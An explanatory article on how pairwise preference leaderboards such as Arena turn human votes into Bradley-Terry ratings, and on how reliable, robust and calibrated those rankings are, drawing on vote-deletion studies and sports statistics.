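# How far pairwise preference leaderboards predict AI model behaviour in new settings

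## How votes between two answers become a ranking

A preference leaderboard ranks AI models using people's votes. Each voter puts a question to two models and picks the answer they like better, and a formula from sports statistics turns these votes into a score for each model. Many requests, such as writing a scene for a novel, have no single correct answer, so an ordinary test can't grade them. Tests also become outdated because their questions end up in the text used to train models, whereas voters keep asking new ones. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) gave both reasons in *Chatbot Arena* for building what is now the largest public leaderboard of this kind.

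Chatbot Arena started as a student project at the University of California, Berkeley. LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, published the launch post, *Chatbot Arena* (2023), on 3 May with a table covering eight days of votes. Vicuna-13B, a small open model, ranked first with a rating of 1169. The site later changed its name to LMArena and then to Arena, and AI developers now cite its rankings widely. What a high rank predicts about a model depends on how the ratings are produced.

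### One battle

Arena calls a single comparison a battle. A visitor enters a prompt, such as one from 2023 that asked for five ways to write software with fewer bugs, and two unnamed models answer side by side. The visitor votes for one of them or, if neither is ahead, keeps chatting with the same pair until one is. Chiang and colleagues also gave voters two buttons for when no winner emerges, "tie" and "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after the vote and then, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026), draws new models for the next prompt.

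Arena hides the models' names so that people don't vote for a brand. According to its *FAQ*, votes don't count if they are cast after the names are revealed or in the mode where visitors choose the two models themselves. Chiang and colleagues also filtered out conversations containing words like "Claude" or "OpenAI", which could reveal a model's identity.

Nobody tells voters what "better" means. Chiang and colleagues chose paired comparison partly because they saw no way to hold so many users to one grading standard, and because choosing between two answers is easier than marking each out of ten. However, a vote doesn't include the voter's reason. One person may have found a bug in the code and another may have liked the friendlier tone, but both votes are recorded in the same way.

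In March 2026 Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles without the visitor asking for one. It started counting votes from these battles on 12 May, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). The battles include the earlier conversation, and their prompts tend to be longer and harder, with more coding and detailed instructions. Arena found two biases in the votes: voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage when they came from the same company as the model used earlier in the chat.

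### From votes to ratings

The statistical core is the Bradley-Terry model. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952, according to the survey by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. Every competitor gets one positive number, its strength, and the chance of winning is its share of the two strengths:

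P(A beats B) = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

A model three times as strong as its opponent should win three battles out of four. Strengths are awkward to print in a table, because what matters is their ratio, so leaderboards show a logarithm instead. Set each rating to 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the strength, plus any constant, and write *a* and *b* for the two ratings. The same formula then reads:

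P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

This is the Elo curve used in chess ratings. Chiang and colleagues write it with *e* in place of 10, which changes only the size of the units. Multiplying their coefficients by 400/ln 10, or about 174, converts them to the chess scale. Arena describes the conversion as multiplying by 400 and adding 1000, which is right for coefficients already in powers of ten, and calls the step "purely cosmetic".

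Rating gaps convert to winning chances as follows.

| Rating gap | Odds for the higher-rated model | Chance that it wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 to 1 | 50.1% |
| 7 | 1.04 to 1 | 51% |
| 30 | 1.19 to 1 | 54% |
| 100 | 1.78 to 1 | 64% |
| 200 | 3.16 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |

For the 30-point row, 30 / 400 is 0.075. Ten to the power 0.075 is 1.19, and 1.19 / 2.19 is 0.54.

The rating gaps people tend to argue about correspond to small differences in win rate. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first for text at 1,527, seven points above Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Taken at face value, that lead means Carbon would win about 51 of every 100 battles between them. The top fifteen models were within 34 points of each other, so the formula predicts that the leader would beat the fifteenth about 55% of the time. Granite 4.1 8B, a small and very cheap model,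 was much further down at 1,305. It trailed the leader by 222 points but should still win more than one in five battles against it.

The formula uses only the gap between two scores, *b − a*, so adding 500 points to every model would leave every predicted chance unchanged. Statisticians therefore have to set an arbitrary reference point. Fang and colleagues list the usual ways to do this, which are to fix one competitor's value or to make all the values sum to zero. Scores from fits with different reference points can't be compared directly. GPT-4 Turbo led Arena's table in December 2023 with 1217, while Gemini 2.5 Pro leads with 1124 in the worked example for *Arena-Rank*, the ranking code that LMArena published in December 2025. On the November 2026 list, which scores both models in one fit, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks higher, at 95th, and that version of GPT-4 Turbo ranks 284th.

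A rating only compares a model with the others in the pool. It doesn't show whether any of their answers are good. If two models both answer a question wrongly and voters prefer the more polite answer, the model that gave it gains rating points.

### Fitting the ratings

With just two models, simple arithmetic gives the ratings. If A wins 64 battles out of 100, the gap is 100 points. With hundreds of models, a computer searches for the set of ratings that makes the recorded votes most probable. It starts from trial ratings and, for each vote, works out the probability they gave to the voter's actual choice. The penalty for that vote is minus the natural logarithm of this probability, so it is 0.11 if the probability was 90% and 2.30 if it was 10%. The computer then adjusts the ratings until the total penalty stops falling. This method is called maximum likelihood estimation or, here, logistic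 regression.

The fit can compare models that Arena never paired. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, then A should beat C 76% of the time. The leaderboard depends on these indirect comparisons because its 427 models make 90,951 possible pairs. Spreading the 9.2 million votes evenly would leave only about a hundred per pair, and the actual spread is very uneven because Arena retires old models as new ones arrive. Bradley-Terry replaces the 90,951 winning chances with 426 free numbers (one fewer than the models, because of the arbitrary constant). This works only to the extent that the models fall into a single order.

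Arena also has to correct for how often each pair of models meets. Under its policy document, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), public models mostly have equal chances of appearing, but Arena may show new and leading ones more often. To compensate, Chiang and colleagues divide each vote's weight by the probability of drawing that pair, so if one pair comes up ten times as often as another, each of its votes counts a tenth as much. Arena concludes that the scores "remain unbiased" however it sets the sampling. That is fair if "unbiased" refers to the scores expected from an imaginary tournament in which every pair meets equally often. In the long run, the weights affect the scores only if the Bradley-Terry formula doesn't hold exactly, in which case they determine how much each opponent counts towards a model's score.

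The same method can adjust for the biases in the converted chats. Sports statisticians have long added a term for home advantage to the difference between two teams' ratings, and they estimate its size along with the ratings. Arena does this for the left-hand position and for the shared company, and adjusts for an answer's style in a similar way.

### Ties

The Bradley-Terry formula allows only a win or a loss, but voters can also choose a tie. LMSYS's post *Chatbot Arena* (7 December 2023) describes Arena's first solution, which was to count a tie as half a win and half a loss. In the fit, a tie then pulls the two ratings towards each other, because a forecast of 50% has the lowest penalty for half a win.

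With ties in the data, the "54%" for a 30-point gap is an average score rather than a win rate. If a third of the battles between two such models were ties, the favourite would win fewer than half of them, with about 38 wins, 33 ties and 29 losses in every 100 battles.

Some statistical models give ties their own probability, and Fang and colleagues point to two, by Rao and Kupper (1967) and by Davidson (1970). In Davidson's model, a tie is most likely between equals and becomes less likely as the difference in strength grows. That fits football well enough, but it may not fit chatbots, because a voter might press "tie" when the question was so easy that any model would get it right. Such a vote is evidence more about the question than about the two models. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) re-examines what a draw means in this kind of rating.

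"Both are bad" fits the formula even worse. A rating system based only on differences can at most count it as a draw, so the only button that lets voters express an absolute judgement has the same effect as praise for both answers. This problem doesn't arise in the converted chats, because Arena discards skipped votes and every remaining vote picks a winner.

### Why Arena dropped running Elo updates

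For its first seven months Arena rated models the way chess federations rate players, with a small correction after every game:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the expected result comes from the Elo curve. K limits how much a rating can change in one game. With K at 32, a model rated 100 points above its opponent gains about 12 points if it wins and drops about 20 if it loses. The opponent's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

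The problem is that the ratings depend on the order of the battles. If two models start at 1000 and each wins one of two battles, the winner of the second finishes about three points ahead. This is useful in chess, where players improve and decline, so recent games should count for more. Updating ratings after each game also helps because chess players are scattered over the world.

Neither reason applies to AI models. The method assumes that a model with fixed weights is equally strong in its first and thousandth battles, and Arena holds the complete record of games. LMSYS had noticed that ratings from running updates varied considerably. As a stopgap, it shuffled the battles into 1,000 random orders and combined the results, which steadied the scores but made the margins of error too wide. In December 2023 it switched to a single Bradley-Terry fit over all the battles, which does not depend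 on their order. The ranking hardly changed, but the ratings became more stable and the confidence intervals, the ranges within which each true rating plausibly lies, became more accurate.

The assumption that models don't change caused some trouble at once. OpenAI had replaced the March 2023 version of GPT-4 with a June version, and Arena had treated the two as one model. When LMSYS separated them to suit the new method, the older version scored 1201 and the newer 1152, which implies that the older one would win about 57% of battles between them. LMSYS didn't know why. Users may have preferred the older version, but it had left the site in late June, so it had never faced the models that arrived afterwards, and the visitors or their questions might also have changed. LMSYS brought it back to collect more votes, and after about 1,000 of them it was still doing well. Such differences in opponents,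 visitors or questions could affect any comparison between models that competed at different times. LMSYS also conceded that companies can alter a hosted model without notice, and that it could only try to identify specific versions.

University of Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a comparison of rating systems in which Elo's results depended heavily on how users configured it, which supports Arena's decision to stop using it. But the most consistent system was Glicko, which e-sports leagues use, rather than Bradley-Terry, which Arena chose. Bradley-Terry was accurate only when each model had a similar number of comparisons, and otherwise it could make a new model look stronger than it was. Arena now waits for at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model, and the code from December 2025 includes reweighting for models with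 fewer battles. Those steps probably help, though reweighting doesn't add votes.

### Arena today

According to Arena, the student project became a company in 2025 and has raised $250 million from investors. In *$100M in eight months*, its chief executive, Angelopoulos, put the totals in mid-2026 at more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly visitors. The text leaderboard uses about a ninth as many votes. The difference presumably includes votes on pictures and video, and votes that don't count towards any ranking. In late June, The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reported just over 10 million anonymous side-by-side comparisons.

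Arena now has separate leaderboards for text, web search, questions about images and documents, building websites, and making and editing pictures and video. Most of them use battles, but Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026 for models that carry out tasks in many steps, draws largely on signals from users' behaviour.

Arena's income comes from the firms it ranks. It began selling evaluations to AI developers and other companies in September 2025, and in eight months that business was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. In a January 2026 press release, LMArena named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the firms it works with. Developers can enter unreleased models under codenames, try several variants, and see the scores in private before choosing one to publish. Arena also gives developers some of the conversations to help them improve their models.

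None of this shows that the rankings favour paying customers. Arena publishes its ranking code and a fraction of the votes, which gives outsiders more to check than most companies would, but outsiders can audit only the published votes. The private trials matter for a different reason, because a developer who tests many variants on Arena's voters learns what those voters like.

### Three things a rank might predict

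The Bradley-Terry rating that puts Gemini 4 Carbon in first place on Arena is a forecast only about further votes there, from the same stream of visitors, with the same sort of prompts and the same opponents. This mix of voters, prompts and opponents is called the comparison distribution. Anyone can test the forecast by setting some votes aside and checking how often the favourite wins them.

A company choosing a model for its own staff needs the ranking to hold for people who aren't Arena's visitors and don't ask Arena's questions. Arena (2026) gives a first indication of how well it holds, because it also ranks the same models on software and IT prompts alone, which account for about a third of the text votes. Gemini 4 Carbon still leads that list, but by one point. Claude Opus 4.7, in its high-effort setting, moves up from tenth to fifth. Claude Fable 5.2, eighth overall, drops out of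 the top fifteen, and GPT-6.1 Sol is eleventh. With gaps this small, some of the reshuffling will be chance. The leader's rating is also 22 points higher on the software list, but that means nothing by itself, because adding a constant to every rating leaves the gaps between models unchanged. This comparison also changes only the subject of the prompts, and the voters are still Arena's visitors.

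The boldest inference is from a model's rank to behaviour that nobody voted on. People take a high rank as a sign that a model is good in general, and so perhaps that it gets its facts right, or that it won't delete files without permission when it works on someone's computer. The formula has no term for either. A model loses points for a false statement only if the voter notices it and minds, and a text battle involves no files to delete. The inference could still be sound if whatever makes answers popular also makes models accurate and careful, but more votes of the same kind can't establish that. Testing it requires measuring the behaviour separately and comparing the two rankings. Arena (2026) began to do this in July 2026 with a leaderboard that takes factual accuracy into account, followed in October by an Alignment Index that compares 27 models across 90,000 sessions of real work.

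## Whether a fresh set of votes would give the same ranking

Arena's text ranking, based on 9.2 million votes, is reliable to the extent that the same number of new votes, from similar visitors asking similar questions, would reproduce it. Its validity is how far it measures what people take it to measure. If voters always picked the longer answer, Arena could reproduce its ranking almost perfectly, but the ranking would measure length. Validity still depends on reliability, because if the order of two models would change with the next batch of votes, that order is little evidence of which is more accurate or safer.

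### How many votes it takes to separate two models

Start with two models that only play each other, and ignore ties. Say model A truly wins 51% of the time, which is a gap of 7 rating points. In a sample of *n* votes, its share of wins will miss 51% by some chance amount. The typical size of the miss is the standard error:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n), or about 0.5/√n when p is near one half

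About 95% of samples land within 1.96 standard errors of the true figure. To tell 51% from a dead heat at that level of confidence, 1.96 standard errors must come to no more than one percentage point:

1.96 × 0.5/√n = 0.01, so n = (0.98/0.01)² = 9,604

Even with 9,604 votes, the test will miss A's real lead about half the time, because A's observed share will fall short of 51%. Raising the chance of detection to 80% takes about 19,600 votes.

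The number of votes needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so small gaps take far more votes. About 50 decisive votes, not counting ties, are enough for a 100-point gap and about 520 for a 30-point gap, but a 1-point gap needs about 460,000. The second-ranked model on Arena's main text list had 20,779 votes, and 15,792 on Arena's version without ties, so about a quarter of its battles ended in a tie. At that rate, getting 9,604 decisive votes would take nearly 13,000 battles between the same two models.

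Arena almost never has that many votes for one pair. The Bradley-Terry fit makes up for this by pooling each model's votes against all its opponents. Near an even match, one percentage point of win rate corresponds to 7 rating points, so the 95% margin on a model's rating is very roughly 680/√n, where *n* is now the model's total number of votes. A model with 1,000 votes has a margin of about 21 points either way, and reducing the margin to 2 points takes a hundred times as many votes.

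### Arena's intervals and the range of ranks

Arena shows a 95% confidence interval beside each score. On a list from shortly before 22 November 2026, the leader had 1,526 ± 10 from 4,273 votes and the runner-up had 1,522 ± 5 from 20,779. The rough formula gives margins of 10.4 and 4.7. For models with very many votes, Arena's margins are somewhat wider than the formula's, presumably because the opponents' ratings are uncertain too.

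Arena used to get these intervals from the bootstrap. It drew a new set of votes at random from the old set, with repeats allowed, refitted the ratings, repeated this many times, and kept the middle 95% of the results. In its December 2025 ranking code, Arena replaced the bootstrap with a much faster direct formula. With either method, the interval reflects chance variation in which votes came in, but not changes in the voters, the prompts or the opponents.

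Since November 2025 Arena has also shown a "rank spread", the best and worst ranks that the models' intervals allow a model to have. The best rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose upper end is above its lower end. The leader's interval ran from 1,516 to 1,536, and only two other models had upper ends above 1,516, so its spread was 1 to 3.

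Further down, the spreads get very wide. A Moonshot model in 24th place, with 3,995 votes, could have been anywhere from 9th to 50th. The models from 20th to 50th place all scored within 16 points of one another, so even a model with many votes can still have a wide spread. A Google model in 21st place had 132,181 votes and a margin of only 3 points, but its spread ran from 13th to 31st.

Arena counts two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap, which can happen even when their score intervals don't. The leader's spread was 1 to 3 and the fourth model's was 3 to 10, so they are tied at third place, but the fourth model's score interval ended at 1,513, below the start of the leader's. To compare a particular pair, it is better to calculate the margin of error on the difference between their scores. If the two errors are independent, that margin is the square root of the sum of the squared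 margins. For the top two models it is √(10² + 5²), or about 11 points, while the lead was only 4. The lead had grown to 7 by 22 November, which is still well within chance. The leader was 19 points ahead of the fourth model, with a margin of about 12, so that difference is probably real.

Even if the 95% intervals are correct, about 21 of the 427 should miss the model's true score. The model in first place is also more likely than most to have had a lucky run of votes. This is one reason it matters that developers can test many variants in private and publish one.

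Rankings for a single subject are even less reliable, because they use only some of the votes. On one such list, Arena reported a margin of error of 25 points for the leader, which had 605 votes. Its 19-point lead over the runner-up could easily be due to chance, even though a gap of that size separated first place from fourth on the main list.

Entering the same model twice under different names would directly test reliability. Critics of Arena argued that identical copies could get substantially different scores. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the scores were within a reasonable confidence interval and that the critics had left the intervals out. Both sides could be right, because two copies with 1,000 votes each could easily end up 20 points apart by chance, and 20 points can move a model dozens of places on the current list.

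### The same votes under different formulas

The choice of formula can also make a ranking unstable. With the running Elo updates that Arena dropped in December 2023, the ratings depended on the order of the votes. *Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) simulated 1,000 games between two models that both started at 1400, then shuffled the same results into up to 10,000 orders. The ratings were steady when the better model won at least 60% of the games, but when it won about half, the two ratings kept crossing, and a single order could leave the wrong model ahead. A larger K in the Elo formula made this worse. Averaging over 100 or more orders made the ratings stable.

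The choice of K alone could also determine the ranking. In a simulation with three models, A beat B in 75% of games and B beat C in 51%, while A and C never met. Averaged over 100 orders of the games, the scores put C above B with K at 1 (1361 to 1343), but B above C with K at 16 (1341 to 1333). Boubdir and colleagues saw a similar pattern in human votes on 400 prompts. Two Flan-T5 models, whose votes split 64 to 36, kept their ranking without averaging, while two Dolly models, whose votes split 51 to 49, needed averaging to keep theirs.

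Averaging over reshuffles removes only the effect of the order of the games. A model with a 51% chance of winning each game will still lose the majority of 1,000 games about one time in four, and every reshuffle contains those same losses. A single Bradley-Terry fit has the same limitation.

In *Ranking Unraveled*, Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025) compared Elo and Bradley-Terry with Glicko and a Markov chain method. University of Michigan Engineering's advice on leaderboards is based on this comparison. The Markov chain method simulates walkers moving between models. At each step, a walker picks one of its current model's matches and goes to the winner with a probability of 80%. The models where walkers gather rank highest.

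They ran all four on two sets of votes. The Chatbot Arena set had 244,978 battles among 57 models, spread very unevenly, with 954 to 30,416 per model. The SLAM set came from a controlled comparison of 11 models and had 2,858 battles, with 501 to 529 per model. One test took every trio of models in which A had beaten B more often than not and B had likewise beaten C, and checked whether the final ranking kept that order. In another test, they fitted the ratings on 75% of the votes and predicted how many of the remaining battles each model would win.

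| Method | Trios kept in order, Arena | Trios kept in order, SLAM | Prediction score, Arena | Prediction score, SLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 68.2% | 52.5% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Bradley-Terry | 77.3% | 56.7% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Glicko | 56.5% | 53.3% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Markov chain | 51.4% | 51.7% | 0.77 | 0.88 |

The prediction score is an F1 score, which here measures how much the predicted and actual win counts overlap. If a method predicted 80 wins and the model got 100, the score would be about 0.89. So Elo's score of 0.90 doesn't mean that it picked the winner in 90% of battles, which no method could do with models this closely matched.

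The trio test isn't easy to interpret either. SLAM has only about 52 battles per pair, so each pair's win rate has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Many of the recorded majorities must be due to chance, and a good method should sometimes produce a ranking that differs from them.

The clearest result is that the rankings depended more on the rating method when the battles were uneven. On SLAM, every pair of methods had a rank correlation of at least 0.89. On Arena's votes, the correlation was 0.94 between Elo and Bradley-Terry, but 0.81 between Glicko and Bradley-Terry and 0.74 between Elo and the Markov chain. The bootstrap interval that Daynauth and colleagues cite for Arena's Bradley-Terry ratings was only about 2 points either way. Such an interval is calculated with a single formula, so it can be narrow even when another reasonable formula gives a different order.

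Bradley-Terry's weak prediction score on Arena is harder to explain. For GPT-4 Turbo, which had 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses, Bradley-Terry scored 0.82, against 0.95 for Elo and 0.96 for Glicko. Daynauth and colleagues attribute this to the "rare events" problem, where logistic regression misjudges outcomes that are rare in its data. But GPT-4 Turbo's losses weren't rare, since it lost about a quarter of its decided games. A plain Bradley-Terry fit also makes each model's expected wins equal its actual wins on the votes used for the fit. A large overestimate therefore probably has another cause, perhaps the treatment of ties.

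Daynauth and colleagues advise against using Elo, despite its top score on Arena, because its results varied most when they tried 100 settings for each method. They also question Boubdir and colleagues' remedy. In an appendix, they averaged Elo over 10,000 orders of the SLAM votes, then repeated the process, and two models swapped places. This is weaker evidence against the remedy than it seems, because averaging over so many orders leaves very little noise from vote order. The two models must have been nearly tied, so no method could rank them with confidence.

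### Glicko's rating deviation

Daynauth and colleagues recommend Glicko, which Mark Glickman developed for chess in 1995, for large, uneven sets of votes. Glicko gives each player a rating and a rating deviation, which works like a standard error for the rating. The deviation starts large and shrinks with every game, won or lost. In chess, it grows again while a player is away, since their skill may have changed.

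After a batch of games the deviation becomes:

new deviation = 1/√(1/σ² + 1/d²)

Here σ is the old deviation and 1/d² is the amount of information in the new games. Games give the most information when the players are evenly matched and the opponents' ratings are well established. Chess players usually start with a deviation of 350. One game against an equal opponent with a well-established rating lowers it to about 247, a hundred such games to 35, and a thousand to 11.

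Glicko uses the rating deviation instead of Elo's fixed K to determine how much each result changes a player's rating. A newcomer who beats an equally rated, well-established opponent gains about 175 points, but after a hundred games the same win adds only about 3. The opponent's deviation also affects the predicted result. Under Elo, a player with a 200-point lead has a 76% chance of winning, but Glicko lowers this to 68% if the opponent is a newcomer with a deviation of 350.

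For chatbots that don't change, Glicko's rating deviation gives nearly the same information as a Bradley-Terry margin of error. A deviation of 11 after a thousand games means a 95% margin of about 21 points, the same as the rough formula gives for Bradley-Terry. Daynauth and colleagues like Glicko because it keeps a model with few battles from ranking too high. But the least-tested model in their Arena data had 954 battles, and by then a starting deviation of 350 would have almost no effect on its rating. Glicko would help with a model that had only ten votes, but Arena wouldn't list a model with so few.

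### Removing a handful of votes

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested whether deleting a tiny share of the votes, chosen for their influence on the result, could change the top of a ranking.

Testing every possible set of deletions would take too long, so the researchers used a statistical approximation. For each vote, they calculated an influence score, which estimates how much the gap between two models would change if that vote were removed. They then deleted the votes whose removal was estimated to shrink the gap most, refitted the ratings on the rest, and checked whether the order had changed. They started with the closest pairs on either side of the cut-off, such as first and second place. Because they refitted the ratings, every change they report is real. But the approximation can miss some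 changes, so a ranking that passes the test could still change if a different set of votes were deleted.

In a public set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, deleting two votes (0.003%) moved one preview version of GPT-4 Turbo (1106) above another (0125) into first place. Deleting three votes changed the top five. The two deleted votes were losses by the 1106 version to Vicuna-13B and StripedHyena-Nous-7B, which ranked 43rd and 45th. An AI judge, GPT-5.1, rated both votes as atypical.

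Deleting two votes could reverse the order because the two versions were almost level. Suppose a model has 7,000 votes and loses a battle that it had a 90% chance of winning. Deleting that loss raises its rating by roughly a tenth of a point, so two such deletions can overturn a lead of perhaps a fifth of a point. The usual margin of error with 7,000 votes is about 8 points, so the confidence intervals already showed that the order of these two models was little better than chance.

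The percentage can also be misleading. By similar arithmetic, about fifty well-chosen wins account for the 4-point lead on Arena's recent list. Those wins are just over 1% of the leader's own votes but about 0.0005% of all 9.2 million votes, most of which involve neither of the top two models.

Huang and colleagues also removed a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes 100 times, and the top model stayed first in 77 of those runs. In all the other datasets, the top model stayed first every time. A ranking can therefore depend on a few particular votes even if it usually survives random deletions.

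A confidence interval doesn't show whether a ranking depends on a small share of the votes, and collecting more votes doesn't fix that weakness. If two models split 10,000 votes 5,100 to 4,900, deleting 201 of the winner's votes, about 2% of the total, reverses the result. With a million votes split in the same proportions, the confidence interval is ten times narrower, but deleting about 2% still reverses the result. This matters if something other than chance could affect 2% of the votes, such as a group of visitors with unusual tastes or a faulty filter. The confidence interval also depends on the assumption that votes are independent, which the deletion test doesn't need. Huang and colleagues point out that the same people may vote on several prompts, and ten votes from one person are weaker evidence of public preference than one vote from each of ten strangers.

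The test was repeated with an older Arena rule, under which models shared a rank if their intervals overlapped. Changing the set of models in first place then required deleting 29 votes instead of two, still only 0.05% of the total. This result is more serious, but when two intervals are close to overlapping, a small change in the votes can make them overlap.

The most robust set of votes was from MT-bench, which has 80 prepared questions with answers from six models. With human judges, 92 of the 3,355 votes (2.7%) had to be deleted before Claude-v1 replaced GPT-4 in first place. Huang and colleagues attribute this robustness to the expert judges and the careful questions. The expert judges can't fully explain it, because an AI judge's votes on the same benchmark were also fairly robust, at 1.7%. MT-bench also compares only six models, so fewer are close to first place.

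Proposals for making crowdsourced rankings steadier include asking voters how sure they are and filtering out prompts that don't separate the models. Including fewer requests for poems and film recommendations might well make the ranking easier to reproduce, but people would then learn less from it about which model they would enjoy using for those requests.

### Adding and reversing votes

*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, May 2026) extends the method to adding votes, reversing votes and removing a whole model. The table shows how many changes it took to replace the top competitor. The figures for added votes come from the paper's mildest version of that test, in which someone can choose who plays but the higher-rated side always wins. The search stopped once the changes reached 5% of the votes.

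| Votes or games | Huang and colleagues: deleted | Oyarhoseini and colleagues: deleted | Reversed | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human voters (57,477) | 2 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge (49,938) | 9 | 9 | 6 | 22 |
| Vision Arena (about 29,850) | 28 | 50 | 25 | none found |
| WebDev Arena (10,501) | 18 | 179 | 12 | none found |
| MT-bench, human judges (3,355) | 92 | 92 | 46 | none found |
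| NBA basketball (109,892) | 17 | 24 | 15 | 77 |
| ATP tennis (278) | 6 | 6 | 3 | none found |

Reversing a vote usually has about twice the effect of deleting it, because it takes away a win and adds a loss. The two teams' deletion counts differ for several sets, most of all for WebDev Arena. They may have handled ties differently, and neither search is certain to find the smallest number of deletions. The weakness isn't limited to chatbots. In the basketball row, deleting 17 of over 100,000 games changed which team ranked first.

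Adding nine battles to the human Chatbot Arena votes changed the leader, even though the favourite in each one won. The choice of which models meet can be enough to decide which of two nearly tied models ranks higher.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues then applied a stricter test, in which the lower model had to finish so far ahead that its interval lay entirely above the other's. On average, this took 13 times as many changes as reversing the order alone. For the models in 22nd and 23rd place on Chatbot Arena, it took 19 deletions instead of two. Nineteen votes could probably make this much difference only if at least one of the models had very few votes. The exact number is also somewhat uncertain because they used an approximate formula for the intervals.

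The ranking as a whole was much steadier than its top place. Kendall's tau measures this as the share of model pairs in the same order as before minus the share in the opposite order. After 30 reversals chosen to do the most damage, tau on the Chatbot Arena set was still about 0.985, which means that only about 15 of the 2,016 pairs among its 64 models had changed order. Thirty random reversals had almost no effect on the ranking.

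Removing a single well-connected model from Chatbot Arena, along with its 6.2% of the votes, changed the rank of 28 other models, one of them by ten places. Models that are rarely compared directly are ranked against each other through shared opponents, so removing one such opponent weakens many comparisons at once. On MT-bench, removing the most influential model eliminated 30% of the votes but left the other models in the same order.

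Influence scores can also improve data collection. Twelve extra battles chosen by influence score narrowed a model's interval by between 0.2% and 0.7%, compared with less than 0.1% for random ones. The gain is small, but it only requires choosing opponents differently.

Someone who wants to cheat could use the same knowledge. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a few hundred planted votes, among some 1.7 million, significantly changed the top of Chatbot Arena's ranking. Proposed defences include requiring voters to identify themselves, limiting how fast anyone can vote, and looking for suspicious patterns. Honest but careless voters also distort the ranking. In another study Huang and colleagues cite, replacing 10% of the votes with coin flips moved two models by up to five ranks.

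## Whether rating gaps predict how often the favourite wins

A rating gap forecasts how often one model will beat another. On the Elo curve, a 100-point lead means a 64% chance of winning. These percentages could be wrong even if a fresh set of votes reproduced the whole ranking. For example, favourites with a 100-point lead might win only 58% of the time.

Forecasts are calibrated if things happen as often as the forecasts predict. The check is to group battles by the favourite's predicted chance of winning and count how often the favourite won in each group, which should be about 64% of the time where the prediction was 64%. Accuracy in picking winners is the share of battles won by the side with the better predicted chance. It doesn't measure calibration, because someone who gives every favourite 51% picks the same winners, and so has the same accuracy, as someone who gives every favourite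 99%.

### Two ways to score a forecast

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the favourite wins and 0.49 if it loses. Log loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability forecast for the actual result. Bradley-Terry fitting minimises the same penalty. Lower is better for both scores.

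Suppose favourites win 55 of 100 close battles and 85 of 100 one-sided ones, and four people forecast all 200.

| Forecaster | Close battles | One-sided battles | Winners picked | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 55% | 85% | 70% | 0.188 | 0.555 |
| Ben | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.210 | 0.611 |
| Carl | 75% | 99% | 70% | 0.217 | 0.741 |
| Dora | 50% | 50% | no picks | 0.250 | 0.693 |

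Ana, Ben and Carl all pick the same winners. Ben is perfectly calibrated, because he gave 200 favourites a 70% chance and 140 of them won. Ana is calibrated too, but she scores better because she can tell a close battle from a one-sided one. Carl can also tell them apart, but he is far too confident. He gave a 99% chance to fifteen favourites that lost. Each of those mistakes adds 4.6 to his total log loss, whereas a single mistake can add at most 1 to his total Brier score. Carl therefore ranks behind Dora, who knows nothing, on log loss but ahead of her on the Brier score.

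### Upsets in five sports leagues

An upset is a win for the lower-rated side, and the upset frequency is the share of contests that are upsets. In *Parity and Predictability of Competitions*, Ben-Naim, Vazquez and Redner counted upsets in more than 300,000 games. They treated the team with the better record at that point in the season as the favourite. They skipped games between teams with equal records, ignored home advantage, and counted a tie as half an upset.

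| League | Years | Games | Upset frequency | Estimate from their model | Elo gap with the same upset rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English top-division football | 1888–2005 | 43,350 | 45.2% | 45.9% | 33 points |
| Major League Baseball | 1901–2005 | 163,720 | 44.1% | 41.3% | 41 points |
| National Hockey League | 1917–2004 | 39,563 | 41.4% | 38.3% | 60 points |
| National Basketball Association | 1946–2005 | 43,254 | 36.5% | 31.6% | 96 points |
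| National Football League | 1922–2004 | 11,770 | 36.4% | 30.9% | 97 points |

The last column is a conversion with the Elo curve, to make the leagues comparable with AI ratings.

Their model estimates how often upsets happen from final league tables alone. It gives the underdog the same chance *q* of winning every game, however far apart the two teams' records are. Over an infinitely long season, the teams' shares of wins would be spread evenly between *q* and 1 − *q*, with a standard deviation of (½ − *q*)/√3, which shrinks as upsets become more common.

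Real seasons are short, so luck increases the spread in teams' win shares. American football teams played about 14 games a season. If every game were a coin flip, their win shares would have a standard deviation of about 0.13, but the real figure was 0.21. For baseball teams, which played about 155 games, the corresponding figures were 0.04 and 0.084. To allow for luck, Ben-Naim and colleagues simulated leagues in which each team played a fixed number of games, and looked for the value of *q* that best reproduced the real spread. The estimates put the five leagues in the right order but are about five percentage points too low for basketball and American football.

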